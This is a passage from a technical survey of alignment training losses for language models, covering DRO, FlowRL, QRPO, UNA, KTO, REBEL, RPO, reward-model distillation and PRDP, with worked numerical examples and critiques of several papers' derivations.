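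The paper rules out training directly on the forward KL because this would require either sampling from the unnormalised ideal model or knowing its partition function. Distributional policy gradients do estimate the partition function, but the objection is reasonable for a model that answers varied prompts.

In the paper's summarisation experiments with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, GPT-4 preferred summaries from the model trained with the reverse-KL objective to human-written ones in 84.0% of comparisons, against 82.0% for standard RLHF. Preference distillation reached 83.9%, and REBEL, which regresses reward differences, reached 82.5%. The two methods without a reward model scored much lower, with 59.0% for preference maximum likelihood and 55.6% for DPO.

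## Matching reward values

Much of the feedback on a language model is a score for a single answer. For example, a user clicks thumbs-up under a reply, or a program passes seven out of ten tests. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, argue that such scores are far more plentiful than preference pairs, which usually have to come from paid raters. They add that as models improve, comparing answers gets harder because both are good. A developer can turn scores into pairs, but each pair records only which answer is better, not by how much.

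At the target policy, a completion's implicit reward equals its actual reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$, so a single completion and its score already give an equation. Squaring the difference between the two sides gives a pointwise loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\ell_\pi(y)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution the training completions came from. The equation holds for each completion separately, so the completions can come from the policy itself, old chat logs or a stronger model. This is a practical advantage over the reverse KL, which needs new samples from the policy throughout training. A pointwise loss can also raise the probabilities of two good completions to the same prompt at once. Matrenok and colleagues point out that a loss on relative rewards pushes those probabilities apart even when both completions are better than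 what the policy currently generates.

### Why the partition function stays in the loss

In the running example, the target log-ratio of C is its reward minus $\log Z$, or 0.811. Without $\log Z$, the target would be 1.504, which corresponds to a probability of $0.20\times e^{1.504}=0.90$. Leaving out $\log Z$ would also give B a probability of 0.60 and A a probability of 0.50. The three probabilities sum to 2.00, the value of $Z$, instead of 1, so no policy can match all three targets.

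A loss on pairs subtracts one completion's equation from the other's, which cancels the constant $\log Z$. A pointwise method uses only one completion, so $\log Z$ remains and the method needs a value of it for every prompt.

When the completions are on-policy, a wrong value of $\log Z$ adds noise but does not change the average direction of training. If $\mu$ is the current policy and we treat the sampled completions as fixed when differentiating, the gradient of the loss is $2\beta^2$ times the gradient of the reverse KL, and the constant averages out because $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero. The method's main attraction is that it accepts any data, but with offline data $\nabla\log\pi$ no longer averages to zero, so a wrong constant pushes the policy in a wrong direction.

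### Learning the constant alongside the policy

Richemond and colleagues call their method direct reward optimisation (DRO). They replace $\beta\log Z(x)$ with a second neural network, the value function $V(x)$, which reads the prompt and outputs a number. Both networks train on the same squared error. If $\delta$ is the current error on one completion, gradient descent gives

$$\delta=r(x,y)-V(x)-\beta\,\ell_\pi(y),\qquad \Delta V\propto\delta\,\nabla V(x),\qquad \Delta\pi\propto\beta\,\delta\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

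where $\Delta V$ and $\Delta\pi$ are the steps for the two networks' weights. A positive error means that the completion scored better than $V$ and its log-ratio account for, so the step raises both $V$ and the completion's probability. In practice, Richemond and colleagues divide the policy's step by $\beta$, because training went better that way.

Suppose the data in the example come from the reference policy. Before training, all log-ratios are zero, and the best-fitting value is the average reward, 0.509. The errors are then −0.509 for A, 0.184 for B and 0.995 for C, so the first steps lower A's probability and raise those of B and C. As the policy moves away from the reference, the best-fitting value rises. It reaches 0.693 at the target policy, where B's probability is back at 0.30 and all three errors are zero.

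The policy's step resembles ordinary reinforcement learning with $V$ as a baseline. Because the completions are offline, leaving out $V$ would bias the gradient as well as make it noisier. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy is a squared log-ratio averaged over the data, and its gradient matches that of the usual KL penalty only when the data are on-policy.

Richemond and colleagues prove that $\pi^*$ and $V=\beta\log Z$ are the only solution if the data distribution covers exactly the completions that the reference policy can produce. As with the pairwise equations, the requirement that probabilities sum to one fixes the constant.

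This proof depends heavily on coverage. If the data contain only A and C, any $V$ of at least 0.336 allows zero loss. Some of these solutions make C less likely than before training, as happened with EXO's loss on the same pair. With a single completion per prompt, the untrained policy already has zero loss if $V(x)$ equals that completion's score. In practice, having to generalise prevents this, because the value network can't memorise every prompt's score and also predict well on similar prompts. DRO therefore needs no pairs, but it relies on prompts resembling one another or recurring with different completions.

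Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO, a method for thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. They used two T5 models that are small by current standards and UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored answers in which a prompt can appear several times. Google's PaLM 2 judged the models' answers.

| Share of comparisons won (%) | T5-Large (770M) | T5-XL (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| DRO against the starting model | 78.9 | 81.5 |
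| KTO against the starting model | 67.5 | 78.2 |
| DRO against KTO | 63.4 | 57.5 |

Richemond and colleagues tried three values of $\beta$ for KTO but ran DRO at a default of 1, which favoured KTO. However, KTO needs yes-or-no labels, so they labelled an answer good if its score was above the batch average. DRO trained on the scores themselves, so some of its lead may come from better data rather than from the value function.

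Comparing versions of DRO isolates the effect of the value function better. In shorter runs on the 770-million-parameter model, DRO beat the starting model 76.6% of the time. That rate fell to 72.1% when all the prompts in a batch shared one value, and to 55.5% when one network served as both the policy and the value function.

One can also eliminate $V$ algebraically. For a fixed policy, the best value for a prompt is the average of $r-\beta\ell_\pi$ over the data, and substituting it turns the loss into the variance of that quantity. Estimating a variance takes at least two completions per prompt, and with exactly two, the loss becomes a squared error on the reward difference. Richemond and colleagues tried to use only one completion per prompt by taking the variance across the prompts in a batch. The resulting model beat the starting model but did worse than the version trained with a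 value network.

### Trajectory balance

The same loss also comes from research on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build an object step by step and aim to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. The usual picture is a quantity of water $Z$ that enters at the start and divides at every step as the policy's probabilities dictate. For text, where only one sequence of steps leads to each completion, the amount that arrives at $y$ is $Z(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$. Training aims to make this equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. In the example, 2 units enter, and 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90 should arrive at A, B and C. Taking logarithms and squaring the difference gives the trajectory-balance loss:

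$$\big(\log Z(x)+\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-r(x,y)/\beta\big)^2$$

Multiplied by $\beta^2$, this is the pointwise loss, and a learned $\log Z$ is DRO's value function divided by $\beta$.

In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied trajectory balance to models that write long chains of reasoning. Standard reinforcement learning tends to settle on one way of solving a problem, and they hoped that matching a whole distribution would preserve the others. A three-layer network takes the language model's internal states, averaged over the prompt, and outputs $\log Z$. They sample eight answers per prompt from the policy, so the data are nearly on-policy. They prove that the squared loss and the reverse KL have the same expected gradient, which is the on-policy result above.

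With answers of up to 8,000 tokens this loss was unstable, because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens and its gradient grows with length. FlowRL's final loss is

$$w\left(\log Z(x)+\frac{\ell_\pi(y)}{|y|}-\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)^2$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\hat r$ is the reward after subtracting the mean of the eight answers and dividing by their standard deviation. The weight $w$ corrects for answers that a slightly older version of the policy wrote, and Zhu and colleagues clip it to stay near 1.

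Dividing by length changes the target, and the solution is no longer $\pi^*$. Zero loss now requires $\ell_\pi(y)=|y|\,(\hat r/\beta-\log Z)$, so a 2,000-token answer needs twice the log-ratio of a 1,000-token answer with the same reward. Zhu and colleagues also multiply the reward by 15 ($\beta\approx0.067$ in the notation used here), which gives an answer one standard deviation above its group's mean a reward term of 15. Its log-ratio per token can never exceed the average of $-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over its tokens, which is usually below 1 for text the model wrote itself. The two sides of the equation can't come close to matching, so the size of each update depends almost entirely on $\hat r$.

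That makes FlowRL look much like GRPO, a variant of PPO that also scores each answer against the mean of its group. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless report that FlowRL improves on GRPO by an average of 10.0% and on PPO by 5.1% on mathematics benchmarks, and that it produces more varied solutions. The gains may be real, but it is less clear that matching the distribution produced them.

### Estimating the constant from the dataset

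A dataset with several scored completions per prompt offers a way to avoid the second network. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* proposes computing

$$\hat Z(x)=\sum_{j}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y_j)}{\beta}\right)$$

over the completions $y_j$ that the dataset contains for the prompt, and putting this estimate into the pointwise loss. The paper describes DRO's joint training as unstable and presents this as the simpler alternative.

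The formula omits most of the terms in the definition of $Z$. If the dataset has only A and C, the estimate is $0.50+0.90=1.40$ instead of 2, and the loss gives them target probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64, leaving none for B. The problem is much worse in a real dataset, which contains a vanishingly small share of the possible completions. If a prompt has a single completion of 100 tokens, each with probability one half under the reference policy, the completion's probability is $2^{-100}$, and its logarithm is −69. The estimate has only one term, so the reward cancels and the target probability is exactly 1, whether the score was good or bad. With several completions, the targets still sum to one over the dataset.

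When completions are sampled from the reference policy, the right estimate is the plain average of $\exp(r/\beta)$, without the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Completions sampled from other models need importance weights.

The paper reports that its method beat DRO, KTO and supervised fine-tuning on six models. On Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o preferred the answers of the model trained with the method to those of the fine-tuned model 89.1% of the time. Training on the bare rewards, without the estimate, lowered that rate only to 87.0%, and on the other five models the rate fell by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points. With a quarter of the completions per prompt, training with the estimate did worse than training without it on five of the six models, although those runs also had less data. The estimate changes the targets drastically, so it is surprising that removing it matters so little, and these results are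 weak evidence that the method works for the reason the paper gives.

### Choosing a reward whose partition function is known

Matrenok and colleagues avoid estimating $Z$ by changing the reward. They observe that $Z$ depends only on how rewards are distributed among the reference policy's completions, so if that distribution has a known shape, the sum over all texts reduces to a short integral. Their method, quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), gives the rewards a known shape by replacing each one with its quantile:

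$$R_q(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\big)$$

A completion that scores at least as well as 70% of the reference policy's completions gets a reward of 0.7. By definition, 70% of the reference policy's completions have a quantile of 0.7 or less, and the same goes for every other number between 0 and 1. The quantile rewards of reference completions are therefore uniform on that interval, for any prompt and any original reward without ties. Averaging the exponential over a uniform distribution gives

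$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)$$

At $\beta=0.1$, $Z$ is about 2,203 and $\beta\log Z$ is 0.770. For every prompt, a completion should therefore become more likely if it scores higher than 77% of the reference policy's completions, and less likely otherwise.

The formula fails if the reward takes only a few values. In the running example the quantiles are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and at $\beta=1$ the true partition function is 2.04, whereas the formula gives 1.72. For such rewards, Matrenok and colleagues estimate the average exponential directly. For other rewards, they estimate the quantile. Before training, they sample 1 to 20 completions per prompt from the reference policy, score them, and count how many each training completion equals or beats. With one reference completion, the estimated quantile can only be 0 or 1. One completion was enough in some of their best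 runs, where the training data came from a stronger model. When the data came from the reference policy itself, more samples steadily improved the result.

Changing the reward also changes the target policy. The new policy is most similar to best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the model writes $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The highest of $N$ uniform quantiles has density $N t^{N-1}$ at quantile $t$. A target policy with reward $\log R_q$ weights each quantile by $\exp(\log t/\beta)=t^{1/\beta}$, which gives exactly this density when $N=1/\beta+1$. QRPO uses $R_q$ instead of $\log R_q$, but the two target policies are similar for small $\beta$, because nearly all the probability is near $t=1$, where $\log t\approx t-1$, and shifting the reward by a constant has no effect. At $\beta=0.1$, the average quantile is 0.900 for QRPO's target policy and 0.917 for best-of-11.

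Matrenok and colleagues also tried the logarithm and found it slightly worse in preliminary runs. One could use any other function $f$ of the quantile, with $Z=\int_0^1\exp(f(t)/\beta)\,dt$.

Using quantiles makes $Z$ exact but discards the size of the original rewards. A completion that beats every reference sample gets a reward of 1 whether it is slightly better or far better. The target policy also has the same KL divergence from the reference on every prompt, which is 1.30 at $\beta=0.1$. On a prompt where all the answers are about equally good, the original objective would barely change the policy, but QRPO's target changes as much as on any other prompt, perhaps in response to noise in the reward model. The benefit is that a given $\beta$ has the same meaning across tasks with different reward scales.

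### Leaving the constant out

*UNA* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) drops the partition function and directly minimises the difference between $r$ and $\beta\ell_\pi$. It presents this as theoretically sound and gives a proof that the reward $r=\beta\ell_\pi$ yields the optimal policy of the KL-regularised objective.

The proof begins correctly. It applies the log-sum inequality to the objective and concludes that the maximum requires $\pi/(\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta))$ to equal some constant $1/\lambda$ for every completion, so that

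$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ell_\pi(y)+\beta\log\lambda$$

It then sets $\lambda=1$ as a special case. But the policy's probabilities must sum to one, which forces $\lambda=Z(x)$, as a more general derivation in the paper's appendix shows. Setting $\lambda=1$ therefore assumes that $Z(x)=1$. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the condition holds exactly when the reward has the form $\beta\ell_\pi$. A policy's implicit reward has this form, but the rewards in training come from human raters or a reward model, and nothing makes them take it.

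The problem is clearest when every completion has a positive reward. Matching these rewards would require every log-ratio to be positive, so every completion would have to become more likely than under the reference policy. This is impossible because the reference probabilities already sum to one. More generally, the average log-ratio over the reference policy's samples equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, so it can never be above zero.

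When no policy can match the rewards, minimising the squared loss gives a compromise. In the example, this is the policy that minimises $\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,(r(y)-\ell_\pi(y))^2$ subject to the probabilities summing to one. A Lagrange multiplier gives the condition $r(y)-\ell_\pi(y)=c\,\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ with the same $c$ for all three completions, and solving numerically gives $c=0.577$. The first row of the table shows the resulting policy, and the other rows repeat the calculation after shifting all three rewards by the same amount.

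| Rewards used | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given: 0, 0.693, 1.504 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| With 5 added to each | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| With their average, 0.509, subtracted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| With $\beta\log Z$, 0.693, subtracted | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

In the first row, the best and worst answers end up equally likely, although the target gives C nearly twice the probability of A. Better optimisation would not help, because the target policy has a higher loss than the policy in this row (0.480 against 0.382). Adding 5 to every reward should change nothing, but here it moves the policy most of the way back to the reference. Subtracting the average reward helps a good deal but does not solve the problem, because $\beta\log Z$ is above the average reward unless all the rewards are equal.

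Wang and colleagues normalise rewards before training, which probably removes much of the error. But normalising over the whole dataset can't remove the differences between prompts, so an easy prompt on which every answer scores well still has a larger $Z$ than a hard one.

The contradiction is also less visible with real data than in the example, because the loss covers only the completions in the dataset. A policy can make all of them more likely at once by taking probability from texts that nobody scored. If scores lie between 0 and 1, $\beta=0.03$ as in UNA's experiments, and the implicit reward is not rescaled further, a mediocre answer with a score of 0.5 has a target log-ratio of 16.7, which would make it 17 million times as likely as before. This is possible because long answers have such low probabilities, but the training signal is then much like that of supervised fine-tuning on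 good and bad answers alike.

UNA's results were nonetheless good. On Mistral 7B, training on scores gave 55.1 on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, and 37.3 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. DPO reached 44.8 and 26.3. The best learning rate for training on scores was six times DPO's, so larger updates may explain part of the gap. UNA also has an online version, which samples answers from the current policy and scores them with a reward model. It slightly outperformed PPO on most tasks and took 6.5 hours, compared with 8 for PPO. The missing constant does little harm in this version because it only adds noise when training is on-policy.

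KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) has its own constant, the reference point, which *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* describes as $z_0=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the average log-ratio of the policy's own completions. The loss is proportional to $1-\sigma(u)$ for a completion that users liked and to $1-\sigma(-u)$ for one they disliked, where $u=\beta(\ell_\pi(y)-z_0)$. At the target policy, $u$ equals the completion's reward minus the average reward of that policy's completions, because $\log Z$ appears in both $\ell_\pi$ and $z_0$ and cancels. In the example, $u$ is −0.885 for A, −0.192 for B and 0.619 for C. A separate reference point for each prompt would therefore cancel the partition function, but according to Richemond and colleagues, KTO treats the reference point as constant across the prompts in a batch. Even with the right reference point,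 the loss does not lead to $\pi^*$. If 70% of users like an answer and the two kinds of label have equal weight, its expected loss is proportional to $0.7-0.4\,\sigma(u)$. For a fixed $z_0$, this keeps falling as $u$ grows, so $u$ has no finite target for this answer or for one that everybody likes.

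## Matching reward differences

With a second completion to the same prompt, a loss on rewards no longer needs a value for the partition function. Write

$$e(y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\ell_\pi(y)$$

for the residual of a completion, meaning the part of its reward that the implicit reward does not account for. At the target policy, every completion to a prompt has the same residual, $\beta\log Z(x)$. Squaring the gap between two residuals gives the reward-difference loss:

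$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(e(y_1)-e(y_2)\big)^2\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big([r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]-[\beta\ell_\pi(y_1)-\beta\ell_\pi(y_2)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The partition function cancels exactly, and the loss still uses the size of the reward difference, which a preference label discards.

In the running example, the target difference in implicit reward is 1.504 for C over A, 0.811 for C over B and 0.693 for B over A. The last two add up to the first, so one policy can meet all three targets. Adding 5 to every reward moved UNA's solution most of the way back to the reference policy, but it leaves these differences, and therefore the solution here, unchanged.

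For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$-2\beta\,\big(e(y_1)-e(y_2)\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

so training moves the implicit rewards apart when their difference is too small and together when it is too large. If a policy already favours C over A by 2, the next step brings it back towards 1.504. A lone label saying that C is better gives no such stopping point.

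### REBEL

Gao and colleagues turned this loss into a full reinforcement learning algorithm. Their complaint about PPO is that it keeps four large models in memory (the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value network) and relies on heuristics such as clipping. REBEL needs neither the value network nor the clipping. In each round it samples one completion from the current policy $\pi_t$ and another from a base distribution $\mu$, which can be an offline dataset or $\pi_t$ itself. It scores both and fits the next policy by least squares:

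$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\min_\pi\sum\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2$$

The reference here is $\pi_t$, so it changes every round. With exact fits and $\beta=1$, the probability of C in the example rises from 0.20 to 0.45, then 0.70, then 0.86. Because the reference changes, $\beta$ sets only the size of each step, so Gao and colleagues call $1/\beta$ a learning rate.

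The REBEL paper also connects its method to the natural policy gradient, an older method that measures a step by how much it changes the policy's distribution instead of its weights. Solving REBEL's regression approximately, with one step of the Gauss–Newton method, gives a version of the natural policy gradient update. This version subtracts the partner's reward from each completion's reward as a baseline, which reduces the noise.

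REBEL comes with a guarantee about average reward. Suppose that in every round the regression's mean squared error is at most $\epsilon$ on new pairs from the same sources as the training pairs. Pick any policy $\tilde\pi$ for comparison, and let $C$ be the largest value of $\tilde\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$. With a suitable learning rate, at least one policy $\hat\pi$ among those from $T$ rounds satisfies

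$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]\ \le\ O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}}+\sqrt{C\,\epsilon}\right)$$

Because $\epsilon$ is an average, it can be small even if the regression is badly wrong on some completions, as any learned model will be, provided that they are rare in the training data. The coefficient $C$ is larger when the comparison policy produces such completions often. If $\mu$ is the untrained policy in the example, $C$ is 2.25 for the target policy and 5 for the policy that always answers C. At least one completion of each pair should come from the current policy. Otherwise the bound needs another coefficient for how well the data cover that policy.

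The guarantee is much weaker for long texts. If $\mu$ gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of one half, a policy that always gives that answer has $C=2^{100}$, which makes the bound too large to be informative. The $O$ also hides a factor in the first term, the square root of the logarithm of the number of possible completions, because the proof starts from a uniform distribution over them. For 1,000-token answers and a vocabulary of 50,000, that logarithm is about 10,800, so the bound would become informative only after tens of thousands of rounds. Starting from a trained model should replace the logarithm with the KL divergence between $\tilde\pi$ and that model, which is usually far smaller.

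Extra rounds did not always help. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and paired the best with the worst, which widens the reward gap. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, the score was 34.5 after one round, 30.4 after two and 30.0 after three. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training prompts. Updating the reference model each round could also contribute, because it weakens the constraint to stay near the original model.

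### Reward-aware preference optimisation

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) introduced a more general version called reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO). NVIDIA's developers had already trained their model with DPO and noticed that some rejected answers were only slightly worse than the chosen ones. DPO ignores this and keeps widening the gap, so the model "unlearns" good answers. RPO sets a target for the gap instead:

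$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\mathbb{D}\Big[\beta\ell_\pi(y_1)-\beta\ell_\pi(y_2)\ \Big\|\ \eta\,\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{D}[a\,\|\,b]$ is a distance between the policy's difference $a$ and the target $b$, and $\eta$ scales the rewards. The squared distance gives the loss at the start of this section. NVIDIA used a different one, which converts both differences into preference probabilities and takes the KL divergence between them:

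$$\mathbb{D}[a\,\|\,b]=\sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)}+\big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}$$

Both distances are zero only at $a=b$, but they weigh errors differently. If the policy's difference is 0 and the target is 4, the KL distance is 0.60. If the policy's difference is 4 and the target is 8, the KL distance is only 0.016, because both values imply a near-certain preference. Half the squared error is 8 in both cases. The KL distance is therefore much less sensitive to errors when the reward differences are large.

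NVIDIA set $\eta=1$ and ran three rounds on 300,000 pairs, starting from the DPO model and using the model from each round as the reference for the next. On IFEval, the model followed the instructions in 61.7% of prompts before the first round, 78.2% after it and 79.9% after the third. NVIDIA also used more pairs than in the DPO stage and filtered them less strictly, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the reward gaps alone.

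Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, use the general form to compare the design choices one at a time. They point out that with the squared distance only the ratio $\eta/\beta$ matters, since raising $\eta$ is equivalent to lowering $\beta$. In both versions a perfect match gives the target policy for $\beta/\eta$. But with the KL distance, $\eta$ also determines where a pair falls on the logistic curve. At $\eta=10$, the target probabilities for all three pairs in the example exceed 99.9%, so they carry little information beyond the ranking. If $\eta$ is too small for the scorer's units, the target probabilities for all pairs are close to 50%. Sun and colleagues used a reward model whose average score changed by only a few tenths of a point during a round of training, and they tried values of $\eta$ up to 100.

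Several other losses are special cases. As the target difference goes to infinity, $\sigma(b)$ goes to 1 and the KL distance becomes $-\log\sigma(a)$, which is DPO's loss. The table also includes cDPO and IPO, two other losses for preference labels. cDPO assumes that a fixed share of labels is wrong, and IPO uses the same finite target difference for every pair.

| Loss | Distance | Target difference | Value for C over A |
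|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL | infinite | ∞ |
| cDPO with 10% wrong labels | KL | $\log(0.9/0.1)$ | 2.197 |
| IPO | squared | ½ | 0.500 |
| Reward-model distillation | squared | reward difference | 1.504 |
| RPO as NVIDIA used it | KL | reward difference | 1.504 |

The first three losses set the same target reward difference for every pair. If C is preferred to B and B to A, the three pairs can't all meet that target, because the difference for C over A must equal the sum of the differences for C over B and B over A.

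Sun and colleagues also list SimPO as a special case, with a reference policy whose log-probability is proportional to the answer's length. They acknowledge that no valid distribution has this form. A more basic problem is that such a reference policy subtracts a multiple of the length from the log-probability, whereas SimPO divides the log-probability by the length.

### Distilling a reward model

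*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) uses the squared loss on a fixed dataset. The method fits a reward model to preference labels, scores each completion once, and trains the policy to reproduce the score differences. This restores the reward model that DPO was designed to remove, but the extra computation is modest. Scoring a completion is much faster than generating one, is easy to do in parallel, and happens before policy training starts. The policy and the reward model can also have different sizes and settings.

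One advantage is that the loss can use any two completions to the same prompt, including pairs that no human compared. Fisch and colleagues prove that it has the same solution as the KL-regularised objective if the dataset is diverse enough. The loss can also limit overfitting. A developer can regularise the reward model or stop its training early, and the reward model's finite scores then limit how far apart the policy's implicit rewards move. DPO's loss has no such limit when each pair has only one label.

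### Image models

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, applied the same idea to diffusion models, which create an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Earlier methods trained these models on rewards using policy gradients, and subtracted an average reward for each prompt to make the gradients less noisy. DPOK learned that average with a value function and had worked on about 200 prompts. DDPO kept a running record for each prompt and had worked on about 400. PRDP compares two images for the same prompt, so it doesn't need the average, and Deng and colleagues report stable training on more than 100,000 prompts.

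The difficulty with images is the log-ratio. Many different sequences of denoising steps can end in the same image, so its probability is an integral that nobody can compute. The probability of one particular sequence is easy, because each step is a draw from a normal distribution. Deng and colleagues therefore define the policy over whole sequences:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(\bar y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\bar y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\bar y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\bar y_2\mid x)}=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

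where $\bar y$ is the full sequence that ends in image $y$. This puts the KL penalty on sequences, which makes it larger than a penalty on images alone. But the reward depends only on the final image, so summing the new target policy over all sequences that end in an image gives back the original $\pi^*$.

In each epoch of the larger runs, the current model generates eight images for each of 64 prompts, and the loss averages over all 28 pairs of images per prompt. Unlike REBEL, PRDP keeps the original model as its reference throughout. Training without clipping was unstable, and the images soon turned into noise. Deng and colleagues fixed this with a form of clipping. For each denoising step, they limit how far the log-ratio can move from its value when the images were generated, then take the larger of the clipped and unclipped errors. Once the log-ratio passes the limit, moving it further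 in the direction that reduces the error no longer lowers the loss.

### All pairs at once

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of completions, but the loss doesn't require going through them. Let $e_1,\dots,e_K$ be the residuals of $K$ completions to one prompt, and $\bar e$ their mean. Expanding the squares gives

$$\sum_{i<j}(e_i-e_j)^2=K\sum_i e_i^2-\Big(\sum_i e_i\Big)^2=K\sum_i(e_i-\bar e)^2$$

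and dividing by the number of pairs, $K(K-1)/2$, gives

$$\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}(e_i-e_j)^2=\frac{2}{K-1}\sum_i(e_i-\bar e)^2$$

The right side is twice the sample variance of the residuals. For the untrained model in the example, with A, B and C each sampled once, the residuals equal the rewards. Their squared pairwise differences are 2.262, 0.658 and 0.480, which average 1.133, the same as twice the variance. At the target policy, all three residuals are 0.693, so the variance is zero.

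Matching all differences is therefore the same as using the pointwise loss with $\bar e$ in place of $\beta\log Z(x)$. As with EXO, small samples do not bias the solution if the policy can represent the target. The gradient is the same whether or not it treats $\bar e$ as a constant, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. However, $\bar e$ must be the mean of the whole residual, because subtracting only the mean reward does not remove the average log-ratio.

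Sun and colleagues subtract the mean of the other $K-1$ residuals from each one, which only multiplies each deviation from the overall mean by $K/(K-1)$. They show that if the completions come from the current policy, the gradient is that of RLOO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses the other samples' average as a baseline. Unlike RLOO, the regression also allows training on other data or taking many steps on one batch. In their offline runs, going from two completions per prompt to four made no significant difference.

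The KL distance also extends to $K$ completions, and with $\eta=1$ this extension has the same form as EXO's loss with its arguments swapped.

When the two completions come from different sources, as REBEL allows, the average squared difference has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e(y_1)-e(y_2))^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(e)+\mathrm{Var}_{\mu}(e)+\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e]\big)^2$$

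Therefore, if the error on pairs is small, the residuals are nearly constant within each source, and the two constants are nearly equal. The proof of REBEL's guarantee depends on this step.

### What it costs

The loss needs two completions to the same prompt, which rules out most chat logs. If the developer generates the completions during training, each prompt takes at least two samples and two scores.

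Matching reward differences also needs a scorer whose rewards are meaningful in size, not just in order. Doubling all the rewards in the example leaves every ranking unchanged but raises the target probability of C from 0.45 to 0.70. A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry model has a natural scale, because its reward differences are log-odds. Star ratings don't, because going from two stars to three may not be the same improvement as going from four to five. Tuning $\eta$ or $\beta$ corrects a scale that is too large or too small overall, but not one that is uneven.

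As an alternative, Gao and colleagues describe a version of REBEL that builds the reward from comparisons. It scores a completion by its probability of beating a fresh sample from the current policy, minus its probability of losing. In the example, C beats a random completion from the untrained policy 71.7% of the time and A does 38.6% of the time, so the target difference is 0.66. This works even when preferences are cyclic, but the solution is no longer $\pi^*$, and the rewards change as the policy changes.

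Errors in the size of a reward are harder to deal with. If the scorer gives C a reward of 4.504 instead of 1.504, the ranking is still correct and a loss that uses only labels would be unaffected. But the reward-difference loss now has a target probability of 0.94 for C. At the start of training, the squared loss also weights the pair of C and A three times as heavily as it should.

A distance with a bounded gradient reduces that weight. For the KL distance, the gradient with respect to the policy's difference is $\sigma(a)-\sigma(b)$, which lies between −1 and 1. At the start, its magnitude for C and A would be 0.49 instead of the correct 0.32. Sun and colleagues found this useful in online training, where several runs with the squared distance crashed and none with the KL distance did. But if the policy can match the targets, it still ends at 0.94 with either distance.

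Their experiments with an imperfect reward model agree with this. They treated one reward model as the true reward and trained a second on its preferences. The 8-billion-parameter model started with an average true reward of 5.28. Online training against the true reward model raised this to 5.66 with the KL distance and 5.62 with the squared distance. Training against the learned reward model raised it only to 5.36 with the KL distance and 5.34 with the squared distance. The learned model's scores kept rising while the true reward fell, so the bounded distance gave hardly any protection against errors in the learned model.

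Fisch and colleagues address the scorer's errors more directly by using several reward models. Their pessimistic version maximizes the policy's worst-case improvement over the reference across these models, after the usual KL penalty. They show that this amounts to adding one more KL term to the distillation loss. Suppose one model gives the usual rewards of 0, 0.693 and 1.504, while another matches it on A and B but gives C the same reward as A, 0. Averaging the two models would raise C's probability from 0.20 to 0.28. The pessimistic policy leaves C at 0.20 and raises B from 0.30 to 0.44, since both models score B above A. Pessimism helps only if at least one model is close to the truth. If they all overrate long answers, for example, the worst case will overrate them too.

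## Matching pairwise preferences

Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, but few could say by how much on a scale that is consistent across prompts. A loss on preferences can use these pairwise choices directly. It requires only the policy, the frozen reference policy and a file of labelled pairs, with no partition function, separate reward model or sampling during training.

### Deriving DPO

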